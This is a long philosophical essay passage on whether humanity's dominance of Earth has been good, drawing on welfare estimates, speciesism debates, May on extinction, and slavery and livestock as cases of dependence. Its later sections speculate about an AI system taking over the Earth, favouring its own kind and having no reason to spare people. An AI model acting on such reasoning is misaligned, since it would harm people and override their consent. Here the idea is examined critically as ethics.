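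The moral weight reflects how much welfare, good or bad, an animal of that kind can have compared with a human. Grilo divides the animal's neuron count by a human's 86 billion and raises the result to an exponent. With an exponent of 0, every animal counts as much as a human. With an exponent of 1, an animal with a hundredth of a human's neurons has a hundredth of the weight, and with an exponent of 0.5 it has a tenth. Average welfare is 1 for an animal that is fully happy all year and 0 for one whose life is neutral. It can fall below −1 because suffering can be more intense than happiness.

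For humans, the total is 8.09 billion × 1 × 0.885, or about 7.16 billion. The 0.885 is a perfect year minus the average time lost to illness and disability. This is generous because it leaves out grief, loneliness and poverty.

Farmed fish show how the weight works. There are about 223 billion of them, and Grilo puts each at 10 million neurons, about 0.012 per cent of a human's total. Raising that fraction to the power of 0.5 gives a fish a weight of about 0.0108. Its average welfare is −5.38, so a year on a fish farm is more than five times as bad for the fish as a perfect year would be good.

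223 billion × 0.0108 × −5.38 ≈ −12.9 billion

On these figures, the suffering of farmed fish alone outweighs all human happiness. But with an exponent of 1, a fish's weight is only 0.000116, and the total shrinks to −0.14 billion, about 2 per cent of the human total.

The table gives the result for each group of animals as a multiple of total human welfare, so −1 would cancel it. Grilo published the figures for exponents of 0.19 and 0.5, and the others come from putting different exponents into the same formula. The farmed animals are cattle, chickens, fish, shrimps and insects.

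| Exponent | Farmed animals | Wild birds, mammals and fish | Soil animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −459 | −35,000 | −17 billion |
| 0.19 | −52 | −6,240 | −418 million |
| 0.5 | −2.48 | −376 | −977,000 |
| 1 | −0.04 | −4.0 | −72 |
| 1.5 | −0.001 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

If only humans and farmed animals count, the world's total welfare is negative for exponents up to about 0.6 and positive above that. If all the groups count, it doesn't turn positive until the exponent reaches a value between 1.25 and 1.3.

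### What drives the result

The exponent matters most, and there is no agreed way to choose it. Grilo prefers 0.5 but calls this a guess. An exponent of 0.19 roughly reproduces the moral weights that the research group Rethink Priorities now endorses, which are based on more than neuron counts. The philosopher William MacAskill in effect used 1 in his book *What We Owe the Future*. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* reports that, with an exponent of 1, humans outweigh all farmed animals by thirty to one, but wild fish outweigh humans.

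Even the neuron counts are uncertain. *Vertebrate neuron counts* (Fabiano 2023), which provided estimates for MacAskill's book, estimates that the average fish has 19.9 million neurons, twice Grilo's figure, and that the average wild mammal has 874.5 million, more than four times Grilo's figure. Some of Grilo's counts for soil animals are guesses by an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

It's also doubtful that neuron counts measure the right thing. Adam Shriver, in a report for Rethink Priorities, found no good evidence that they reliably predict an animal's capacity for welfare, and Browning and Veit call neuron weighting unconvincing. Grilo (2026), in *Metabolic rate and welfare of animal populations*, tried using the rate at which organisms burn energy instead and found that trees or soil bacteria could then dominate the total, which most people would take as a sign that the measure is flawed.

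Animals below some number of neurons may also have no welfare at all. A commenter on Grilo's post suggested that 302 neurons, the number in an adult of one well-studied nematode species, are too few. Grilo replied that a threshold at the level of shrimps would exclude nematodes and mites but keep ants and termites, which have more neurons than shrimps. Ants and termites alone would still outweigh humans thousands of times over with an exponent of 0.5.

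The welfare scores are just as uncertain. Grilo had no direct estimate for farmed fish and derived one from the scores for chickens and shrimps, with half of it coming from shrimps. If a year on a fish farm were only as bad as a perfect year is good (−1 instead of −5.38), the farmed total with an exponent of 0.5 would shrink from −2.48 to about −1, and human and farmed animal welfare would cancel out almost exactly. If fish and shrimps didn't count, chickens' losses would equal only about 40 per cent of human welfare. The total also leaves out pigs, sheep and ducks.

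The last two columns estimate how wild animals are faring now, but a verdict on human dominance depends on how much humans have changed that. If Grilo is right that soil animals have slightly bad lives, and the exponent is 0.5, then reducing their numbers by only one in a hundred thousand would have prevented about four times all the suffering on farms. But the score of −0.25 for these animals is a guess, and if it were +0.25, the same reduction would be a loss of the same size. So anyone who gives soil animals a weight like this can't say whether human dominance has been impartially good or bad without knowing whether those animals' lives are worth living.

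Comparing only humans and farmed animals allows a firmer conclusion. Before farming, there were only a few million people, so nearly all of today's human welfare would be missing from a world in which humans had never become dominant. Someone who thinks that extra happy lives make the world better can count almost all of the 7.16 billion as a gain. Even then, present-day farming cancels the gain unless fish and chickens count for very little or suffer much less than they appear to. This conclusion applies only to the present, because factory farming is less than a century old and the suffering on farms in 1900 would have been a small fraction of what it is now.

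Korsgaard would reject the calculation because she denies that goods can be added across creatures. Someone who thinks that humans may put their own species first, whatever the total, would reject it too.

### May's argument about extinction

If human dominance does more harm than good, the world might be better without humans. May (2018), in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, argued that this may well be true, and that human extinction would be a tragedy all the same. The argument goes roughly like this:

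1. Humans cause enormous suffering to conscious animals by changing the climate, taking over habitats and running factory farms.
2. They are not going to stop soon, and the harm will probably grow.
3. Humans also bring things into the world that other animals cannot, such as art, science and a reasoned sense of wonder. Losing these would be a real loss.
4. But they are not worth much death and suffering. May would not sacrifice even one innocent person to save the works of Shakespeare. If a bomb were about to go off in the Louvre, hardly anyone would save the paintings before the visitors.
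5. Animals do not matter so much less than humans that the harm to them becomes small by comparison.
6. So the harm outweighs what would be lost, and human extinction might make the world better.

Todd May argues that human extinction would be a tragedy in the theatrical sense. Oedipus and King Lear do wrong and bring about their own ruin, yet audiences feel for them, and May sees humanity the same way.

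May has in mind a species that stops having children, so nobody would have to give up their life. He makes this distinction because people who are alive now have a great deal to lose, whereas people who are never born lose nothing. Even this could be grim, as it is in *The Children of Men*, P. D. James's novel about a world in which nobody can have babies and the last generation lives in despair.

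The Shakespeare example is less persuasive than it appears, because people's refusal to kill for *Hamlet* doesn't reveal how much they think *Hamlet* is worth. Most people would also refuse to kill one innocent person to save five others, because they think killing someone is wrong even when it would do some good, not because they value one life above five. The Louvre example avoids this problem, since the rescuers would not be killing anyone. Yet governments pay for museums with money that could have gone to hospitals, which suggests that people accept some loss of life for the sake of art.

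A bigger gap in the 2018 essay is that it weighs animal suffering against art, science and wonder but hardly mentions human happiness. May corrects this in a later book, *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024). He argues that most people's lives contain more happiness than unhappiness, and that humans can enjoy things other animals can't, such as finishing a long project or looking forward to next year. Counting eight billion mostly happy lives makes the case for humans considerably stronger.

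In the book, May imagines a couple who somehow know that their child would grow up to be another Stalin. They ought not to have the child, however much they would love it, and May asks whether the same could be true of everybody's children taken together. The comparison exaggerates the case, because very few children will do harm on that scale, and many will do more good than harm.

Chicago Review of Books' *Making Space for the Question in Should We Go Extinct?* (2024) observes that May's book never fully answers its title question. The book says that the world might be better off without humans if they can't learn to treat the rest of the living world better, and May wrote for Literary Hub that the important word is "might". May also thinks humans could make their existence easier to justify by cutting back factory farming, slowing deforestation, and giving women more education and better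 jobs, which tends to slow population growth. Asking about extinction is meant to make these reforms feel more urgent.

### Philosophical misanthropy

In Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, the philosopher Ian James Kidd reads the book as a work of misanthropy, a term philosophers use for a harsh moral verdict on humanity as a whole. Misanthropes in this sense think that failings such as cruelty, greed and wilful ignorance run all through human life, though they can be fond of most of the people they know.

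Kidd draws on David E. Cooper's *Animals and Misanthropy*, which doesn't rely on the kind of calculation above. People who can see that it is wrong to hurt a pig for no good reason don't need to know how many happy humans would make up for it. Kidd also argues that human reason, which others praise, counts against humans, because the same intelligence and teamwork produce both symphonies and slaughterhouses, and only a creature that understands what it is doing can be guilty of it.

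This is a serious charge about how humans have behaved, but it does not show that the world would be better without them. A surgeon may be vain, greedy and cruel to the nurses, and the hospital may still save more patients with the surgeon than without. Misanthropes disagree about what to do. Kidd distinguishes those who campaign for reform from those who quietly try to avoid doing wrong themselves, and thinks May is torn between the two approaches. Cooper rejects extinction as a goal.

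### Replies to May

*Against Human Extinction*, in Current Affairs, disputes May's claim that the harm will continue. Factory farming began within living memory, and humans existed for about 200,000 years without it. The article argues that it is odd to treat the end of humanity as more realistic than the end of factory farming, and objects that May gave no argument for doing so.

This is largely right as a reply to the 2018 essay. Humans can stop keeping hens in cages without going extinct, and some countries have banned battery cages and sow stalls. But the magazine judges earlier humans too leniently, who helped wipe out many of the world's largest mammals well before industrialization. The number of animals in intensive farms is also still growing. Browning and Veit attribute this to a larger human population and the spread of intensive methods to new countries, and think things would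 be worse if people's attitudes to animals had not improved.

The reply also changes the comparison. It shows that a kinder human dominance would be better than the present kind, which May would readily accept, but not that the present kind is better than no humans at all.

Removing humans might not help animals much. It would end farming, which would be a very large gain, but *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* points out that the Earth could remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and that wild animals would go on starving and eating one another throughout. There might be more of them, because they would regain the farmland. Another species might eventually evolve that farms animals as humans do. The essay takes no firm view on whether human extinction would be good or bad for animals, which seems right given how little anyone knows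 about the lives of wild animals.

As far as anyone knows, humans are also the only creatures that could set out to reduce suffering in nature. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that people who worry about wild animals should want humanity to survive, provided it doesn't spread wild-animal suffering to other planets. Browning and Veit would rather improve wild animals' lives than reduce their numbers. They suggest that people might one day improve those lives by spreading helpful genes through wild populations or managing whole ecosystems for the animals' benefit, but admit that attempts to change ecosystems have a terrible record of unintended effects.

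People have had some small-scale successes in helping wild animals. European governments got rid of rabies in foxes across most of western Europe by scattering bait containing a vaccine, which spared many foxes a dreadful death. They did it mainly to protect people and their pets, and it may have harmed the voles that foxes eat.

The same abilities could make things far worse. Tomasik expects that settling space would greatly increase total suffering, because there would be many more minds to suffer. Kidd wonders whether humans ought to stay and repair some of the damage they have done, but notes that they have always been keener to cause damage than to repair it. The hope that humans will one day help wild animals is a reason to want humans to survive, but it does little to improve their past record, because they have hardly ever used their power over wild animals for the animals' sake.

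## Loyalty to one's own kind as a ground

Someone who thinks human dominance has harmed other animals more than it has benefited humans may still be glad of it, out of loyalty to other humans. Most parents put their own children first without believing that their children matter more than everyone else's, and perhaps it is acceptable for people to favour their own species in the same way. Critics call this speciesism. According to *Science and Speciesism*, Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s and the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it, defining it as a prejudice in favour of one's own species. Singer meant the word to sound like racism and sexism.

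The British philosopher Bernard Williams gives the best-known defence of this loyalty in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), a late lecture published after his death.

### Williams's argument

For centuries, most European thinkers assumed that humans matter to the universe in some way. Renaissance writers praised humans as the most perfect of creatures. Luther thought them wretched and fallen, but assumed that God cared about their condition. Bertrand Russell, who didn't believe in God, dwelt on how tiny and short-lived humans are. Williams suspects that Russell still assumed there was a standard of cosmic importance, since humans can't fall short of a standard that doesn't exist. Williams thinks there is no such standard. If the universe has no point of view, humans are neither important nor unimportant to it.

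Critics often suppose that anyone who puts humans first must believe that humans are more important than other creatures in absolute terms. Williams replies that such a person need only think that humans are more important to us, which is hardly surprising.

A harder objection is that "she's one of us" isn't a reason, since a racist can say the same about a smaller group. Williams answers that racism and loyalty to humans have worked differently in practice. Few racists thought that someone's race was a reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they said that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and helped to keep the system going. But when people hear that someone is trapped in a burning building, the fact that it's a human being is enough to make them go for help.

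Williams admits that favouring humans might still be a prejudice, one so deep that people can't even produce bad reasons for it. But he sees another difference from racism. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. With pigs, that is the only question there can be, because they can't ask for a justification or assess one.

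Another possible reason to favor humans is that they have language or self-awareness. Singer holds that killing a person is more serious than killing most animals because persons are rational and self-aware. Williams asks why those properties should be relevant if being human isn't. If they are relevant because people value them, the same reasoning applies to being human, which people also value. Claiming instead that the world is simply better for containing them relies again on the idea of cosmic importance. Williams adds that it is far from clear why an impartial judge would pick humans, since the spread and variety of insects is at least as spectacular.

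This last step is the weakest. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that someone who thinks humans are no more important than other animals is also judging from a human point of view, and need not imagine that the universe agrees. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied similarly in 2010 that those who care about persons rather than humans appeal to things that people value and to the badness of suffering. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against Savulescu and Singer but concedes much of this. On Grau's reading, Williams can say only that his critics' values have no firmer foundation than his own. That is enough to show that loyalty to humans is not confused, but it gives nobody a reason to adopt it.

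### The observer who feels everything

Many utilitarians explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally, whoever is suffering. Williams argues that being this observer, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on that experience would destroy the planet if they could. He therefore thinks we need to care more about those close to us to stay sane, and that humans extend compassion to animals outwards from their own lives.

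Singer and Savulescu objected that this describes an observer who counts suffering and ignores happiness. Singer has always counted both, and wrote in 2009 that only "an extreme pessimist" would expect such an observer to want the planet destroyed. Grau replies that happiness would be little comfort to anyone who had to feel all that pain. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, Alyosha refuses to build a happy world if it requires torturing one small child to death, and Grau thinks a decent observer would feel much the same.

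Singer has the stronger argument here, because people can weigh harms without undergoing them. A health minister can choose between malaria nets and cancer drugs without having had either disease. But Grilo's estimates for farmed animals give reason to doubt Singer's optimism about the result.

### The aliens

Williams ends with a thought experiment in which intelligent aliens arrive and humans have to decide what to do about them. If the aliens want to kill everyone, the choice is easy. But suppose they are kind, reasonable, and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble, so they plan to painlessly remove human prejudices and some of the peculiarities of human culture.

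Williams expects that humans would divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would campaign under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", appealing to loyalty much as a small nation does when it tries not to be absorbed by a larger one. Williams thinks people already rely on this loyalty whenever they give humans special consideration. They don't need to state it, because no other species on Earth can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

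In Williams's harder version of the case, the aliens study human history and conclude that humans will never improve, and that things will not get better in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Williams doesn't claim that wise aliens would think this. He argues that if they did, people who regard loyalty to humans as a mere prejudice might have to agree, since their own reluctance would look like another self-serving bias. The only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Williams means this to show that justification has to stop somewhere. People who side with humanity at this point have no further argument to give, and he thinks they don't need one.

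Singer's answer was "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would ever decide to remove humanity, but said that if this really were the only way to avoid much greater misery, people should overcome their instinct to favor their own species as they would a tribal instinct. Savulescu allowed that people could resist out of self-interest even if morality required them to give up their lives, but wrote that humans might have reason to create vastly superior beings instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that appealing to self-interest doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether an impartial morality could justify the resistance.

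People can probably justify fighting the aliens without appealing to loyalty to their species. Many people think that everybody, human or not, has a right not to be killed, even when a killing would do more good than harm. They can fight the aliens for violating that right. Williams's dilemma applies only to those who judge acts entirely by their total results, as Singer does.

The question "Which side are you on?" can also have a wrong answer. Suppose a foreign army invades a slaveholding country to free the slaves. A slaveholder who joins the invaders is right to be disloyal to the other slaveholders. People in that position have to ask what each side is fighting for, and they can't learn that from loyalty. The alien case is harder because the aliens want to get rid of everyone, including humans who have done nothing wrong.

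### How much loyalty can justify

Savulescu's most frequent complaint was that species is arbitrary. Being human is a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom, and these facts don't seem to matter morally. If scientists discovered that half the world's people were made of silicon instead of carbon, hardly anyone would think less of their silicon friends. Grau agrees, but argues that the everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics and that everyone would still apply it to the silicon half.

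This is a good reply, but it makes the group less exclusive. If silicon people count as human because they live human lives, membership depends on a way of life, which an outsider could in principle come to share.

Savulescu also cited doctors' practice of disconnecting the feeding tubes of patients in a persistent vegetative state as evidence that people value minds and not mere humanity. Grau borrows a reply from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who pointed out that we don't eat our dead. A human corpse has no mind, yet people treat it differently from meat. Elizabeth Anderson gave another example: people think a child has a right to learn language, but that even the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who thinks each creature's treatment should depend on its own characteristics, accepted that such customs are hard to reconcile with this view, but asked whether people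 should change the customs instead. The examples show that people do care about humanity as such, but not whether they should.

McMahan's own objections to Williams are more damaging. McMahan, a vegetarian, wrote a doctorate under Williams and never dared to ask why Williams was so dismissive of vegetarians, but assumed he had good reasons. In the memoir *Bernard Williams*, he describes finding those reasons in Williams's posthumous lecture and being disappointed, or perhaps relieved.

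One of his objections is that special ties strengthen our reasons to help much more than our reasons not to harm. A mother has a stronger reason to save her son from drowning than to save a stranger, but her reason not to drown the stranger is about as strong as her reason not to drown her son. If membership of the same species works like this, humans may rescue other humans first, but they may not torment or kill an animal that they would otherwise be obliged to leave alone.

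McMahan also argues that closer ties justify more partiality, and that belonging to the same species is a very distant tie, comparable to belonging to the same race. This may underrate the tie, since most people would feel bound to save a drowning stranger before a drowning dog, but would be ashamed to choose between two strangers by race. The difference between helping and harming still holds, however strong the tie is.

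Grau doesn't answer this objection. He argues that being human can count morally, but explicitly leaves open when and how much. He also finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing". Williams allowed that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies. So loyalty may well justify spending money on children's vaccines before sick foxes, but not keeping billions of hens in misery to make eggs cheaper. McMahan's objection rules out only the second kind of favouritism, but that kind includes much of what humans have done to gain and use their dominance.

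### Whether it is a prejudice

Even a limited loyalty might be a prejudice. The philosopher Shelly Kagan long accepted Singer's charge that speciesism is a mere prejudice, but in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) he argues that Singer doesn't succeed in showing this. Racists hold false beliefs about intelligence or character on evidence they would reject on any other subject, whereas speciesists needn't do this. They may find it obvious, on reflection, that human interests count for more, and they are at least consistent if they trust their moral intuitions on other questions too.

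This standard seems too generous, because a racist could also claim to find it obvious that one race matters more, and could trust other intuitions just as readily. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet argues that people shouldn't trust the intuition that humans matter more, because it comes from the tendency to favour one's own group. This argument is less of a problem for Williams, who never says humans are superior, than for anyone who offers the intuition as evidence that they are. A father's love for his daughter also has an evolutionary explanation, and learning it gives him no reason to stop loving her.

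*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* reaches Kagan's conclusion with a different argument. Philosophers who have studied animal ethics for years disagree about speciesism, though they seem equally intelligent, well informed and sincere. If they regard each other this way, neither side can reasonably accuse the other of prejudice, which the paper takes to involve irrationality, neglect of the evidence and bad intentions. This is a fair point about how philosophers should treat those who disagree with them. The paper doesn't claim that the speciesists are right, and its argument gives the rest of us little reason to think so, because well-meaning and well-read people can have biases they don't notice.

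Kagan suspects that most people aren't speciesists but hold a view he calls modal personism, on which a being's interests count for more if it is a person, roughly a rational and self-aware being, or if it could have been one. A baby with a severe brain injury could have grown up to be a person if the injury had never happened, whereas a pig couldn't. Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), replied that Kagan had misconstrued his argument, and that defenders of natural law ethics have long held a similar view, which other philosophers have criticised at length. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015), objected that some babies never have the genes for a brain that could support a person's mind. On McMahan's view of identity, which he admits is controversial, such a baby could not have been a person, because anyone who grew from a different brain would have been somebody else.

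Some philosophers base moral worth on being human mainly because of babies born with severe cognitive disabilities. Kieran Setiya, in *Humanism* (2019), argues that people have a reason to care about human beings that doesn't apply to other animals, and that humans have rights against one another that animals lack. On this view, people born with severe cognitive disabilities have the same worth as everyone else. Anyone who bases worth on reasoning or self-awareness has to explain why a girl who will never speak should count for more than a clever pig, or else accept that she doesn't. Setiya can answer that she is human without giving a further reason, and survey evidence suggests that most people would agree.

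This is a strong reason to include every human, but not to exclude anyone else. *Slandering Speciesism* observes that people have thought being human is sufficient for full moral standing, but nobody has thought it necessary. People have always been able to imagine other kinds of creature as their equals, such as the customers in the *Star Wars* cantina. Kagan's modal personism would also include a self-aware alien, because it counts such an alien as a person. If either view describes what people believe, few people think that humans should come before everyone else regardless of what the others are like.

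### Important to whom?

Korsgaard agrees with Williams that there is no cosmic point of view but is much less willing to put humans first. In *Fellow Creatures*, she argues that importance, like goodness, is "tethered", so whatever is important must be important to someone. Sebo (2019), in *Review of Fellow Creatures*, explains that for humans to be more important than other animals, they would have to be more important to everyone, including the other animals. They aren't, because a hen's life matters a great deal to the hen and the fate of humanity doesn't.

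The same objection applies to a neutral verdict against humans. When May suggests that the world might be better without people, Korsgaard can ask for whom it would be better. On her view, those who say that human dominance improved the world and those who say that it ruined the world both make the mistake of not saying for whom.

Utilitarians can accept that all value is tethered to some creature and still add up goods across creatures. To rule that out, Korsgaard also needs her objection to such adding, or the claim, as The New York Review of Books puts her view, that something is absolutely good only if it is good for everyone. Those claims are much more contentious, and people who reject them can still ask whether humans have done more good than harm. But if they accept that value is tethered, they can't easily keep believing that a human's pain matters more than a dog's equal pain just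 because humans are a superior kind of being.

Korsgaard also denies that the lack of a cosmic viewpoint leaves people free to favour themselves. Following Kant, she argues that when people pursue what is good for them, they treat it as something that others have reason to respect. They make this claim as creatures for whom life can go well or badly. Because animals are such creatures too, people can't consistently make the claim for themselves and deny it to animals. She rejects the idea that humans are "the universe's darlings", a phrase of hers quoted in Metapsychology's *Fellow Creatures*.

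A father can put his daughter first without expecting strangers to do the same. But he does expect them not to hurt her, and he thinks the reason is what it would do to her, not that she is his. A defender of loyalty will then find it hard to explain why the same reason doesn't also apply to hurting a calf.

### If the ruler were an AI system

If an AI system with its own aims came to rule the Earth as humans do now, loyalty to humanity would give people a reason to resist it. They wouldn't first have to prove that they were cleverer or happier than the system. *It's OK to be biased towards humans*, an online essay, argues that nobody needs a justification for putting humans first, and that people who rest human worth on intelligence will have no answer when something more intelligent turns up. Its author would gladly befriend peaceful aliens, and would let future humans hand control to an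 AI system if they freely chose to. So part of the objection to a takeover is that humans wouldn't have consented to it, and that objection doesn't depend on loyalty.

But if people may favour humans because they are human, an AI system may favour other AI systems because they are its kind. Williams discusses a similar argument by Robert Nozick, who said that if people claim the right to eat animals because animals are less intelligent, they must let much more intelligent visitors eat people. Williams answers that it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights while they were trying to eat us. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who thought that an attacking tiger is in the right, and so is the man who strikes it down. This is fine as advice for someone facing a tiger, but it implies that neither side could show the other was mistaken.

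An AI system might not be loyal to anything. A tiger can't think about the interests of tigers in general, and an AI system that cared only about making as many computer chips as possible, for example, might be as indifferent to other AI systems as to people. It is also unclear whether an AI system's own kind would be copies of itself, all AI systems, or every mind shaped by human language, which would include humans.

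Williams's view of reasons makes the problem worse. As Grau explains, Williams thought that people have a reason to do something only if they could reach it by sound reasoning from what they already care about. Savulescu objected that, on this account, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care for them. Grau replies that such parents could often come to care by thinking and using their imagination. Even if that is true of parents, an AI system might start from such different concerns that no amount of reflection would lead it to care about people. On Williams's account, it would then have no reason to spare them.

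McMahan's objection would limit what loyalty can justify, for AI systems as well as for humans. Loyalty would permit an AI system to save its own kind first in a flood, but not to kill or enslave people for the sake of its kind, just as it doesn't permit humans to torment animals for the sake of theirs. People could resist a violent takeover in self-defense, as they could any unjust attack. They would need to appeal to loyalty only in a case like that of the well-meaning aliens, where the new rulers were gentle and competent and most people lived well under them.

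Loyalty can support a favourable judgement of human dominance without making that dominance impartially good. Suppose two children apply for the last place at a good school, and one gets it. Her parents have good reason to be pleased, and the other child's parents have just as much reason to be sorry. Neither reaction is mistaken, but neither is evidence about whether the school chose well. Humans who are glad that humans came to dominate the Earth are like the pleased parents. If another species had come to dominate instead, its members could be glad for the same reason.

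How strongly loyalty supports human dominance also depends on what that dominance is compared with. Loyalty gives people a powerful reason to prefer actual history over dominance by another species, under which humans might have lost nearly everything. But it gives them very little reason to prefer that history over a kinder human dominance, because humans would have kept most of what they gained.

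## Shared aims and interests as a ground

On this ground, human dominance was good for humans because the people who gained power over the natural world had needs and values like those of the people they affected. They ate the same food as everyone else, caught the same diseases and grieved for their children in the same way, so much of what they did for themselves also helped others. Someone can accept this without feeling any special loyalty to humans. It doesn't imply that humans deserved to rule, or that their welfare counts for more than that of other animals, such as hens.

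This could have worked in more than one way. Take a king whose subjects drink from a river. If he drinks from it too, he has reason to keep it clean even if he despises them. He and his subjects have a *shared interest*, meaning a common need that tends to be met for both when it is met for one. If he has a private spring but wants his people to be healthy, they have a *shared aim*, because they want the same outcome. If he has a private spring and cares about nobody, he may still keep the river clean because he needs healthy men for his army. This is *mutual dependence*, in which the powerful need the cooperation of the weak. It can exist between very different creatures, such as beekeepers and bees.

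Two parties can need the same thing without sharing an interest. Two men who both need the last seat in a lifeboat are in conflict because only one can have it. Kant retold a joke that Francis I of France agreed perfectly with his rival Charles V about Milan, since both wanted it.

Much of what humans have gained from dominance can benefit one person without leaving less for others. Jenner's smallpox vaccine worked as well on a labourer's child as on a duke's, because human bodies are alike, and each child it protected was one fewer who could infect others. Land is different, because a field that feeds one family can't also feed another.

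### Conquest and slavery

Conquest and slavery are cases of humans ruling other humans, so they are good evidence about whether a ruler's likeness protects the ruled.

David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to resist them. He thought humanity would require humans to treat these creatures gently, but humans would not owe them justice. The creatures could own nothing and would have to hand over whatever humans wanted. Hume reasoned that rules of justice exist because they are useful. People don't bother with property where there is plenty of everything, and they ignore it after a shipwreck when everyone is desperate. In the same way, the strong gain nothing by respecting the property of creatures who can't fight back. Hume thought that humans plainly stand in this position towards animals. He added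 that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards Native Americans, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

This is hard to accept as a theory of what justice is. A man who robs his paralysed neighbour treats him unjustly, whether or not the neighbour can retaliate. It is more convincing as a prediction of how the powerful behave. The British settlers who came to Tasmania from 1803 had the same basic needs as the Aboriginal people already living there, and this made things worse because both groups wanted the open grassland, the Aboriginal people for hunting kangaroos and the settlers for grazing sheep. The settlers had convict labour, so they had little need for Aboriginal workers. Within about thirty years, violence and disease had reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred.

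Caribbean sugar planters, by contrast, couldn't make sugar without the people they enslaved. Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy* reports that one in three new arrivals died within three years, and that owners generally found it cheaper to work people to death and import more than to look after those they already had. John Newton, a slave ship captain who later campaigned against the trade, recalled a planter in Antigua telling him in 1751 that people there had calculated which was cheaper.

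Deaths exceeded births in Jamaica throughout the eighteenth century. Sheridan (1983) roughly calculated from import and census figures that, without new arrivals, the enslaved population would have shrunk by 3.6 per cent a year in the first quarter of the century and 2.0 per cent a year in the last. At the earlier rate it would have halved in about 19 years, and at the later one in about 34. Sheridan partly attributes the improvement to better food, clothing and living conditions.

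According to a review in History in Focus, the rising price of enslaved people led planters to spend more on their food, housing and medical care, in the hope of more births and fewer deaths. Parliament's ban on the British slave trade in 1807 should have strengthened this motive, because planters could no longer import anyone. But the enslaved population of most of the sugar colonies then fell, and historians disagree about whether conditions improved. *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817–32* (Ward 2022) examines this dispute using the official slave registers. Dependence gave owners a reason to keep enslaved people alive and to take a close interest in women's pregnancies, but no reason to free anyone.

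A defender of common humanity might reply that planters didn't see enslaved people as human, so the likeness could not restrain the planters. Some philosophers think that people find it hard to mistreat anyone they recognise as a fellow human being. They cite George Orwell, who declined to shoot a Fascist soldier in Spain partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. Kate Manne (2016), in *Humanism: A Critique*, argues that this is only part of the truth, because a fellow human being is a possible friend or spouse but also a possible rival, usurper or traitor, who can plot against you or hold you in contempt. Manne thinks that people often commit atrocities in full awareness of their victims' humanity. In one of her examples, a man attacks women to punish them for rejecting him, so he must believe that they could have chosen otherwise.

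David Livingstone Smith (2025), in *Real Dehumanization*, disagrees with Manne, but his view doesn't help the defender much. Smith thinks people really do come to believe that others are subhuman, usually because someone they trust tells them so, but can't help seeing them as human too, and so believe both at once. In Philosophy Talk's *Human, Subhuman, or Both?* (2019), he gives the example of a Romanian woman who took part in a murderous attack on her Roma neighbours in 1993. Talking to a reporter, she called them people, then not really people, then criminals, then vermin. *Humanism: A Reconsideration* (2023), a recent defence of the traditional view, argues that such evidence doesn't disprove it. Whoever is right about the psychology, planters lived for generations beside the people they enslaved, with daily evidence that they were human, and this did little to protect the enslaved.

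On Smith's account, human rulers still have one advantage, which is that most humans are reluctant to kill other people. They have used propaganda, alcohol and religious ideologies to overcome this reluctance, and a ruler who lacked it wouldn't need any of these.

Enslaved people, unlike livestock, could also organise and argue. According to Ward, an uprising in Jamaica in 1831–2 was the immediate cause of Parliament's vote in 1833 to abolish colonial slavery. By then, a great many people in Britain thought slavery was wrong. So common humanity did help in the end, partly because some of the powerful shared the aims of the enslaved, and partly because humans can resist, which Hume's imaginary creatures could not.

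### Pets, livestock and ants

Dependence protects the weak when the strong want something that the weak can supply only if they are doing well. A guide dog has to be healthy, calm and willing, so its owner's needs and its own welfare mostly coincide. But many people who buy French bulldogs want a dog with a flat face, and breeders have produced dogs that often struggle to breathe. Most of those owners love their dogs and want them to be happy, which shows that another aim can outweigh a shared one.

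Farmers depend on hens more than most owners depend on a dog, but a hen keeps laying in a cage, so the farmer can get her eggs without her cooperation. This is how people can rely on tens of billions of farmed animals and still treat most of them badly.

Dependence can also end. Early in the twentieth century, Americans relied on more than 20 million horses and mules. The animals had to be fit enough to pull, so their owners fed them properly and paid for farriers and vets. Tractors and lorries then did the work more cheaply. Horses could pull as well as ever, but hardly anyone needed them to, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

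People who expect powerful AI to have no use for humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks they are wrong about why, because ants could do plenty of things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or checking walls for smoke. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3, so $5 a day should be enough to hire them, compared with about $35 an hour for a human cleaner. A colony that strips a small carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

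Grace argues that humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. People can't tell ants what they want done or what they would give in return, and an ant might not remember the bargain five minutes later. Ants that could understand even a very simple offer, such as honey for leaving the kitchen, would escape being poisoned. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't prevent trade between them. Grace admits that humans might eventually have no skills left to sell, whereas ants can still do things that humans can't. But even without skills, humans could still offer to stay out of AI systems' way.

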